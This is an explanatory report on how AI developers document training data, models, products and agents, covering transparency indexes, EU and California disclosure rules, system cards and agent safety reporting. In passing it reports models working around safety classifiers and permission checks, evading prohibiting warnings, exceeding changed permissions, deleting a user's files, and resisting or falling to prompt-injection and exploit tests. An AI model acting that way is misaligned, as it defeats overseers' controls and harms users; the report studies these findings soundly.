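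| Area | Mean share of available points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power used to build the model | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired the training data | 31% |

The first area has five indicators: the size of the data, its languages, its subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description would allow someone to replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero, and only IBM earned all five points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to give auditors or other outsiders access to its data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the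 tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how many of the test questions were in the training data.

The overall scores of 58 and about 41 are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and altered, split or merged old ones to make the other 36, often with stricter standards. Five of the companies scored in 2024 dropped out, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of about six points, compared with 17 overall.

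Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, prepared their own reports in 2024 but left this to the researchers in 2025. Companies that do so tend to score much lower, partly because some of the information is not public. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% agreed in 2025.

Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. Still, the index is much better evidence that companies disclosed little about their data in 2025 than that transparency fell by 17 points. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey of the field, relies on the index's 2025 results.

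### Why developers leave fields empty

Readers in the studies by Pushkarna and colleagues wanted to know whether an answer was missing because it was unknown or because it was proprietary. Language model developers may also omit an answer because they fear lawsuits. The reason matters because better records help when a developer doesn't know the answer, but a developer that is withholding it needs an incentive to disclose it.

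Developers' ignorance is a good explanation for gaps about individual writers, their consent, and datasets that someone else compiled. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) allows for such gaps in the form that developers must complete under the EU's AI Act. They may enter "not known" for the period in which someone else collected a public dataset. For models released before August 2025, they may also leave gaps if they explain that the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to find. But ignorance cannot explain why eight companies scored zero on the properties of their data, because a company that has trained a model can count the tokens it used and estimate how many were in each language.

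The evidence for commercial secrecy comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary, and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cited trade secrets for withholding details of computing power and model design. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it.

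These explanations are plausible but convenient, and outsiders can hardly check them. IBM and Writer disclose far more and still compete for customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. Rivals would probably gain more from learning how OpenAI or Google builds a much larger one.

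Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and they mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid to settle one. Gebru and colleagues had warned years earlier that a datasheet could expose its creator to legal risk. A recent European case shows how withholding this information may help a defendant. Like Company, a press publisher, is in dispute with Google over the Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the court's adviser considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the court, but a developer that lists its sources may give publishers the evidence that Like Company lacked.

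All this is evidence of a motive, but it does not prove that any particular company stayed silent for that reason. Google did not list lawsuits among the reasons it gave the researchers, though a company worried about being sued would be unlikely to put that in writing.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission wants the summary to help people exercise their rights, especially copyright holders. Its form covers all stages of training and requires different levels of detail for different sources:

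| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages | Crawlers' names and behaviour, dates, types of content, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
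| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its products |
| Text and other data generated by models | The models that produced it |

Providers must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. They do not have to disclose the proportions of the mix, and they report the size of each type of data only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in that band could be thousands of times larger than another.

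The domain list is probably the most useful part for a publisher, but it covers only the top 10% of domains. If a crawler collected content from a million domains, the list would contain 100,000. The owner of a small blog that isn't listed would have to ask the provider whether it had crawled the blog, and the Commission only recommends that providers answer. The Commission's AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

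In the first year, the largest developers mostly ignored the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes what OpenAI and Google published with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as very brief and far less detailed than required. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies were taking advantage of a year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

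Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They graded all five for transparency and usefulness on up to 242 points of detail. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

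A developer can get a high grade by filling in the form well without revealing much. Bria AI, for example, got an A for usefulness with a summary that reported only licensed data, which the form asks very little about. The grades are also somewhat subjective, because one researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores instead of grading the document independently.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can now fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By then the larger developers had begun to comply. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the August count by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, includes training data summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The lab had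 great trouble finding some of them, and it reached OpenAI's only through a general help page about the AI Act. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has listed Claude Opus 4.6 and several Gemini models among those for which it could not find a summary. Some of these summaries may exist, but they are of little use to novelists or local newspapers if even specialists cannot find them.

One summary may also cover several models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, applies to that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows a shared summary only if separate summaries would be identical, and it requires an update at least every six months when further training makes the summary out of date. OpenAI's summary therefore stays accurate only if later releases use the same kinds and amounts of data, or if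 OpenAI revises it when they do not.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and when the developer collected it. It must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. These requirements cover more topics than many model cards do, but the law lets developers decide how specific to be. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms, without details of particular datasets.

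Neither kind of summary replaces a data card. The EU summary is better for a publisher who wants to know whether a developer copied its website, because data cards have no standard list of domains. It is much worse for someone deciding whether a dataset is good enough for a particular job. Suppose the online shop licensed its 10,000 complaints to the developer of a language model. The developer's EU summary would have to disclose only that it had licensed some text. Another company that wanted to train its own complaint-sorting program on the same data would need the shop's data card to learn that the Spanish labels were unreliable.

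## Whether to report on the model or on the product

Readers can't tell how a chatbot will behave from everything a developer publishes about the underlying language model and its training data, because whoever builds the chatbot adds instructions, filters and tools. Meta devised the system card to cover these additions, but most documents now called system cards mainly describe a model.

### How one name came to cover two objects

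Procope and colleagues argued in 2022 that lists of questions about a single model may not explain a system in which several models send signals to one another before the user sees a result. Meta (2022) admitted that system cards had limits too, because its systems change constantly, many of them involve people, and one card may not suit every user while the company keeps trying out new versions. Meta (2023) published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram, and its *System cards* collection also covers systems that generate text and images. Amazon's cloud business took a similar approach when it launched "AI Service Cards" for three services, which match faces, read identity documents and transcribe speech (AWS, 2022).

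OpenAI used the term "system card" differently in March 2023, when it published one for GPT-4. The card credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and it covered usage policies and monitoring for abuse. But its main subject was a named model, and much of it compared an early version of GPT-4 with the version OpenAI launched.

Other developers followed. Anthropic called its 2024 report on Claude 3 a model card and has called its reports system cards since 2025, but it still mixes the terms. The changelog of its card for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card" on 6 February 2026, and an entry four days later mentions the "Opus 4.5 model card". Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare several companies' practices in *Blueprints of Trust* and note that Google mostly publishes model cards, while Microsoft writes "transparency notes" for its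 Copilot products, which serve the same purpose as system cards.

Replacing a model affects the two kinds of system card differently. If Meta puts a better model into Instagram's feed ranking, it has to update the feed-ranking card, but when Anthropic replaces Opus 4.6, the old card stays as it is and the new model gets its own. Reports on frontier models also contain some information about products. OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, for instance, describes refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and later detection of abuse. But OpenAI's safety overview for the same release compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that comparison is little help to someone who wants to know about a particular application.

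### The argument for product reports

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI affects people through the products that they or others use.
2. A product's behaviour depends on its prompts, safeguards and tools as well as its model.
3. A model's test results therefore do not establish how a product will behave.

The claim that AI affects people through products is mostly right. People use the systems built around models and not the raw models, which is why Red Hat, an open-source software company, compares a model by itself to an idle engine on a test bench. But "products" is too narrow, because developers also use models themselves, sometimes before selling them. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A report on the chat application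 claude.ai would have no natural place for this finding.

Attackers can also combine products in ways that neither maker intended. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, the testers eventually got a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. No product report describes the combination that would harm the victim of such an attack.

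There is strong evidence that a product's behaviour depends on more than its model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, but that the two were comparable with safeguards. A report on the model would correctly record an increase in cybersecurity ability, while a report on the product would correctly record little change. Some facts about a model are the same in every product that uses it, such as the data it was trained on and when that data ends (June 2026 for Fable 5.1).

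A model's results could allow a good estimate of a product's behaviour, even if they do not establish it, as long as the product's additions to the model had a predictable effect. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allows a rough check of this, because it gives results for four models both on the bare API and on claude.ai. The table shows how often each model helped with a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one.

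| Model | Helped with harm, API | Helped with harm, claude.ai | Refused harmless request, API | Refused harmless request, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

On claude.ai, all four models helped less often with harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, but the size of the effect varied a great deal. Harmful answers fell by a factor of 11 for Fable 5.1 but only 2.5 for Opus 5. Someone who expected Fable 5.1 to improve by the same factor as Opus 5 would have predicted a failure rate of 2.1% on claude.ai, more than four times the measured rate. Anthropic makes both the models and claude.ai. An estimate for the shoe retailer's assistant would probably be less accurate, because the model's developer has never seen its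 prompt.

### The case for model reports

The same tests also provide some of the best evidence for reporting on models. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The system prompt on claude.ai largely solved the problem, so a report on claude.ai alone would have had little reason to mention it. But outside developers write their own system prompts, and they are unlikely to counter a tendency they don't know about. A weakness in a model's weights could affect every product built on it, and Red Hat points out that a single model can power hundreds of products.

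Safeguards can also fail, and some users have fewer of them or none. Anthropic considers it extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get past the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, and it relaxes some safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5.1. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Tests without safeguards therefore help to show how much damage a failure could do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a simulated network in every completed run. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Such results are more useful to a government preparing for attacks than to a company choosing a chatbot.

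However, even a test without safeguards is a test of a system, because a model needs a scaffold to carry out a long task. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 possible steps. When the scaffold prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. A better scaffold might raise the average further, so results with safeguards off are not an upper limit on what a model can do.

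Model reports also let a developer run some tests once and apply the results to every product that uses the model. Anthropic assessed how often Mythos 5 deceived people or cooperated with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it uses the same model. This inference is reasonable, since filters do not change the weights. A shoe retailer does not have the money or the experts to repeat such tests.

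Finally, there may be too many possible systems to test. A company that offers 3 models, 4 system prompts, 2 safeguard settings and 5 sets of tools has 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 120 configurations. If each needed the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, the total would be 8,880 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. A fourth model would add 40 configurations.

This last objection is weaker than it looks, because testers don't have to run all 120 configurations. Software engineers often test only a selection in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here 20 configurations are enough, because the 5 sets of tools and 4 prompts combine in 20 ways, and the testers can distribute the models and safeguard settings among them so that no pair is missing. These tests could find a prompt that works badly with one particular model, but they could miss a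 fault that appears only when three settings coincide. The number of configurations is a problem mainly for a company that wants to report on everything its customers could build, while a retailer with one assistant has only one configuration to test.

### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single card and states in each section which configuration it tested. The two have identical weights, so Anthropic avoids writing another 200 pages about them. Reporting both together works well for harmful requests, where readers can see the effect of the system prompt.

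Reporting on the product works less well for cybersecurity. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filters were triggered consistently throughout Anthropic's capability tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 does, and it reports no separate results. A buyer of Fable 5.1 has to look up the scores for Opus 4.8 in that model's card.

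Anthropic's conclusion may also be too broad. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic changed the filters so that they block less defensive work. When the filters allow a request, the newer model answers it. Opus 4.8's scores may therefore understate how well Fable 5.1 does the cybersecurity work that Anthropic permits, which is the work a company would buy it for.

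The card also causes confusion by using the name "Mythos 5.1" in three ways. In the summary, it means the model with more permissive safeguards. In the explanation of the tests, it means the model with no safeguards, and in the section on harmful requests, it means the API without a system prompt. A third product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities and is available to all of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise customers. The card mentions Claude Security but has no section about it. That is understandable in a report on a model, but it would be a serious omission in a system card of the kind Meta proposed.

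### Claude Opus 5.5: tests without the production safeguards

In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports tests of the model operating a computer and working as an agent in Claude Code, the company's programming product. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic states that it ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the released model comes with the safeguards the company developed for its most capable models.

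The results are a fair description of the model, and they are useful to anyone who wants to know how much depends on the filters. They do not measure how often Claude Code, as customers use it, complies with malicious requests, and a reader could not work this out from separate results for the model and the filters.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of malicious requests and a filter blocks 90% of them. If the two fail independently, both fail on 2% of malicious requests. But disguised requests may well fool both. Both fail on 10% if the model accepts every request the filter misses, and on none if their failures never coincide. The combined failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10% given the same two component scores, so the developer has to test the model and filter together.

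Outside testers may choose yet another configuration. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, reports a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. The words in parentheses mean that the model ran at its maximum effort setting with the default fallback on. This configuration is closer to what a customer would get than one without safeguards, although many customers will choose a cheaper setting.

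### GPT-5: one product, several models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 as a single product that contained a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that decided which model answered each message. Smaller models took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI's system card gave separate results for the main models. These were more useful to programmers, who could call the reasoning model directly through the API, than to people who used ChatGPT and left the choice to the router.

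An example with invented numbers shows how much the router can matter. Suppose that 80% of users' questions are easy and 20% are hard.

| | Errors on easy questions | Errors on hard questions | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Reasoning model alone | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Product with a perfect router | 2% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Product with a router that misjudges half of the hard questions | 2% | 12.5% | 4.1% |

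The perfect router sends easy questions to the fast model and hard ones to the reasoning model. Knowing that the fast model handles 80% of questions would not let a reader calculate the product's error rate from the two models' overall results. The weighted average of 5.6% and 1.8% is 4.8%, nearly twice the true figure, because the router gives the fast model only easy questions.

If the router breaks and the fast model answers everything, the error rate more than doubles to 5.6%, though neither model has changed. Something like this happened at the launch, when, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the router was down for part of the first day and GPT-5 seemed much less capable as a result. Procope and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they proposed system cards. GPT-5 needed a result for the router and models together, measured on a realistic mix of questions,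 as well as a result for each model.

### A model report with a short product report

These cases suggest writing separate reports on the model and the product, each by whoever knows that subject. A full model report would cover training, general abilities, dangerous capabilities and behaviour without safeguards. A much shorter product report would name the exact model, list what the product's maker added to it, and state which tests the maker repeated with those additions in place.

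Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat propose a version of this. Their system card would include or link to the model card, and would then describe the whole system's intended use, data, test results and limitations. They would also add a record of security and safety flaws. Software companies already use public identification numbers, called CVEs, so that everyone can tell which security flaw an announcement is about. The researchers want similar numbers for AI safety hazards, to make it clear which ones a developer has fixed. If a model's developer assigned a number to a hazard, the maker of each product built on the model could state whether the hazard affected that product. Red Hat has published a system card for its chatbot, Ask Red Hat, which describes the chatbot's main components, data sources and intended scope.

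For the shoe retailer's assistant, the product report could fit on a page:

| Entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's name for the snapshot, and a link to its report |
| Additions | Refund policy in the system prompt, access to order records, a filter for abusive messages |
| Results taken from the model report | General language ability, knowledge of dangerous subjects |
| Tests repeated | 700 refund questions in English and Spanish; 700 attempts to see another customer's order |
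| Not tested | Other languages, conversations of more than 20 messages |

If none of the 700 attempts to see another customer's order succeeds, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.4%. This result is weak evidence about cleverer attacks, but it is much more relevant to the retailer's customers than a virology score.

The retailer's hardest decision is which results to take from the model report without repeating the tests. A sensible rule is to repeat any test whose result the additions could plausibly change. A new system prompt can change refusals and tone, and access to order records creates a new way to leak private information. Neither is likely to give the model new information about viruses, although a search tool might. Because people will sometimes misjudge these effects, the retailer should list the results it took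 from the model report so that readers can question its choices.

Product makers may also object that publishing their prompts and filters would help competitors and attackers. They could mostly avoid this by describing what each one is for, without publishing its text or exact thresholds. For example, saying that the assistant has a filter for abusive messages reveals very little.

The case for two reports rests on examples and reasoning. Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer a design and a comparison of existing documents, but they don't show that buyers make better decisions with such a card, and studies of ordinary model cards have found only modest effects. Still, a single report can clearly miss important information. A report on claude.ai alone could have omitted Fable 5.1's tendency to give practical details about drugs, and results for GPT-5's separate models could not reveal a faulty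 router. Agents would need a longer product report because they act as well as answer. Any product report can go out of date when the product's maker or the model's developer changes something.

### When the product maker does not own the model

Anthropic makes both claude.ai and the model behind it, so it can write a report on each. But many products involve at least two companies, and Liao and Wortman Vaughan note that several parties may adapt the same model in turn. The original developer may train it to follow instructions, an application developer may train it further on specialised data, and users may steer it with their own examples.

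| Arrangement | Who can report on the model | Who can report on the product |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sells its own chatbot | The developer | The developer |
| A retailer rents a model through an API | The developer | The retailer |
| A hospital downloads a model and trains it further | The original developer for the original weights, the hospital for the changed ones | The hospital |
| A small shop buys a ready-made assistant | The model's developer | The assistant's vendor, with the shop describing any instructions it adds |

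A company can report on a product without having trained every model in it, as Microsoft does in its transparency notes. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that the notes cover the data the products use, their safety boundaries, how they can fail and the controls available to customers. However, Microsoft has far more staff than a shoe retailer and closer access to OpenAI.

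The retailer may not be able to see which filters the developer runs behind the API, so it should attribute any statement about those filters, or about the training data, to the developer. The hospital holds the weights, so it has more control but also more to test. Its further training of the model may have weakened the original protections, so it should not simply copy the developer's safety results. The shop may know the least, because its vendor might not disclose which model the assistant uses.

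The model's developer could make all these product reports easier to write by stating the system prompt, safeguards and tools behind each published result, and explaining which results are likely to change in a customer's product. It could also give customers a set of test requests and a method of scoring the answers. The retailer could then run the same requests through its finished assistant and report how far the results differed from the developer's, which it could not do with the developer's scores alone. Some requests, such as those about weapons, would be too dangerous to share widely, so the developer or an outside tester would have to run them on the customer's configuration.

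## What a report on an agent has to cover

A user can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent acts on what the model produces. A browser agent asked to claim a refund for damaged shoes may cancel the wrong order before its user has read anything. A report on an agent therefore has to cover everything a product report does, and also explain what the agent can access, who can stop it and how it behaves over a long task.

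### What an agent adds to a model

A report on a model alone has no section for the subjects in this table. The last column shows what the maker of the refund agent might write.

| Subject | What to report | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent can read, and what it can change | Reads email and past orders; can write only to shops |
| Tools | The software through which it acts | A browser and an email account, but no payment card |
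| Memory | What it keeps after a task, and how to delete it | Order numbers and past claims, until the user deletes them |
| Approval | Which actions wait for a person, and whether one approval covers later actions | Asks before every claim |
| Stop controls | How to interrupt it, and what happens to unfinished work | A stop button, which also discards half-completed forms |
| Other people's websites | Whether it identifies itself and obeys each site's rules | Identifies itself as an agent; leaves sites that ban agents |
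| Irreversible actions | What they are and what limits them | Cancelling an order, at most once per task |

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, has features under most of these headings. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill in forms, negotiate and shop, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Users can let it read their email without letting it send any. It can use stored passwords but cannot read them, and it forgets particular facts on request. It asks the user before sending an email or buying something, and a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet.

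A useful report would include how often an agent asks for approval and how many harmful requests people reject in testing. More approval steps do not always make an agent safer. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worried that people would approve requests reflexively if Muse asked about every small action, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Approval matters most for irreversible actions. Axios mentions Summer Yue of Meta, who described on social media how a different agent, OpenClaw, had deleted files from her Mac.

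### Why results for single answers do not carry over

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful at each step of a 50-step task. If the steps are independent, the chance that it finishes without a harmful action is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A model that gives one bad answer in 100 might look acceptable in a model report, but an agent with the same failure rate per step would do harm in about 39% of these tasks.

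In practice, an agent's steps are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands a request at the start may get every later step wrong, while a simple request may cause no errors. With an average risk of 1% per step, the risk that a 50-step task includes a harmful step could be anywhere from 1%, if all the harmful steps occur in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task contains more than one.

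The risk can also change during a task, which a test of single answers would miss. A malicious web page that the agent reads at step 10 may influence everything it does afterwards, and a false note in its memory may affect the next task too.

| Assumption about a 50-step task | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1% at every step, all steps independent | 39% |
| 1% of tasks go wrong at every step, the rest at none | 1% |
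| Half of tasks have a 2% risk per step, the other half none | 32% |
| 1% for the first 25 steps, then 3% | 64% |
| 1% at every step, but a person stops four in five harmful actions | 10% |
| 1% at every step, but a tired person stops only one in five | 33% |

Apart from the second row, the table assumes that steps are independent once the risk at each step is known.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how problems accumulate with Dots, agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026 to work continuously on a user's behalf. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser. In each run, an agent received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task. Its permissions often changed during the run without the user saying so, and it had to work out the new limits from business records and other clues.

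Moderate violations of those limits occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. If every task had carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 1.3% per task and about 14% over twelve. The higher measured figure fits the idea that risk builds up as an agent carries information from one task to another, although chance or harder tasks could also explain it. None of the violations was severe. OpenAI gives the example of an edit to a shared document, and thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to such violations.

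Other problems may not grow with time. In a separate test, OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a warning that prohibited an action. The model did so in 17.2% of runs when it had four simulated minutes and in 15.0% when it had a year, though it may have done less with the longer allowance. A reader can't predict which problems will grow with time, so developers should publish results for whole tasks of a stated length.

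### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of what developers disclose about agents. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents and describes them as of 31 December 2025. It follows an earlier index by Casper and colleagues, which covered 67 agents in less detail.

The researchers used chatbots with web search to compile a list of 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to meet four conditions:

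- it could do most of a task with little supervision;
- it could pursue a broad goal, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions;
- it could choose its tools and change things outside the conversation;
- it could adapt to new tasks.

The agent also had to be prominent, which meant that it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or that its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to one of several industry groups. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. Agents that only write code or analyse legal documents did not qualify, but Claude Code did, because it can do many other jobs by writing code. The final list had 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

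Staufer and colleagues relied on public sources such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and did not run experiments on the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the results, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

| What the index found | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
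| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with an agent-specific system card | 4 of 30 |
| Agents with published results on capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with a documented way to pause or stop them | 20 of 30 |
| Agents with no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 of 30 |
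| Agents with no clear statement of how they behave on websites | 16 of 30 |

The index has eight safety fields for each agent, covering guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks its developer assessed, internal tests, outside tests, benchmark results, arrangements for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. More than half of these safety fields were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 fields in the index (8%). Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, and chat applications had the lowest, at 44%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

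The researchers marked a field "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. Developers may have thoroughly tested some of the 25 agents for which the researchers found no safety results, but kept the results private or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin.

An empty field for known incidents may mean only that nobody has reported a problem. Staufer and colleagues found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, so this could explain as many as 22 of the 135 empty fields. At least 113 of the 210 other fields, or 54%, are still empty. A filled field can also record a problem. Manus had information in one of eight safety fields, and that field apparently records a security problem, since Manus is among the agents with known incidents or concerns.

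The index counts four agents with system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but its case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. For Claude Code, the index cites a section on agentic misuse in the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The total therefore depends on whether a section of a model's card qualifies or the agent needs a separate document.

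Staufer and colleagues did not count tests of the underlying model as tests of the agent. This is a sensible rule for an index of agents, but it means an agent can have empty safety fields even if its model was tested for months. The results describe prominent, general-purpose agents and may not hold for small companies' products or for agents that AI developers use internally.

### What OpenAI and Meta have published since

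The index is almost a year old, and OpenAI's material on Dots would fill several fields that were empty for most agents in 2025. OpenAI added this material to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix on 29 September 2026. The appendix describes tests of long sequences of tasks and several attempts to take control of the agents.

In one test, an agent received 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs, and 166 of the emails in each run were attacks written by another model. The attacks tried to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments, and none succeeded. If all 16,600 attack emails were independent trials, the true success rate would probably be below about 1 in 5,500. But emails in the same run reach the same agent, so it is safer to count runs. With no successful attacks in 100 runs, the true share of runs in which an attack succeeds could still be as high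 as about 3%.

OpenAI also changed an agent's permissions or the scope of its work during a task. The agents adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The other four were somewhat ambiguous. Human testers found weaknesses in how Dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and repeated some of the tests, then launched the product with some known vulnerabilities. It says attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

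Meta's launch statement for Muse gives more detail on permissions and approval than on results. It explains what Sentinel does but not how often it fails, and it refers readers to a separate article on safety. Among Meta's reports on the underlying model, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers tests of misuse and prompt injection with the model acting as an autonomous agent, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* gives particular attention to the same two risks. Both came out before the Muse agent, so they are a poor guide to how well Sentinel would stop an attack.

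### Who controls what

A developer can report only on the parts of an agent that it controls or can observe. Staufer and colleagues illustrate this with three agents. They rate autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch.

| Agent | What its maker controls | What others control | Safety information the index found |
|---|---|---|---|
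| ChatGPT Agent (levels 2 to 4) | The model and the scaffold | Websites and outside tools | A dedicated system card |
| Perplexity Comet (levels 4 to 5) | The browser in which the agent works | Websites and outside tools | Research on prompt injection, but no safety tests of Comet |
| HubSpot Breeze (levels 1 to 3 in design, 5 in use) | The platform and some of its tools | OpenAI supplies the models; customers design and configure the agents | Security certificates, and an outside test without published results |

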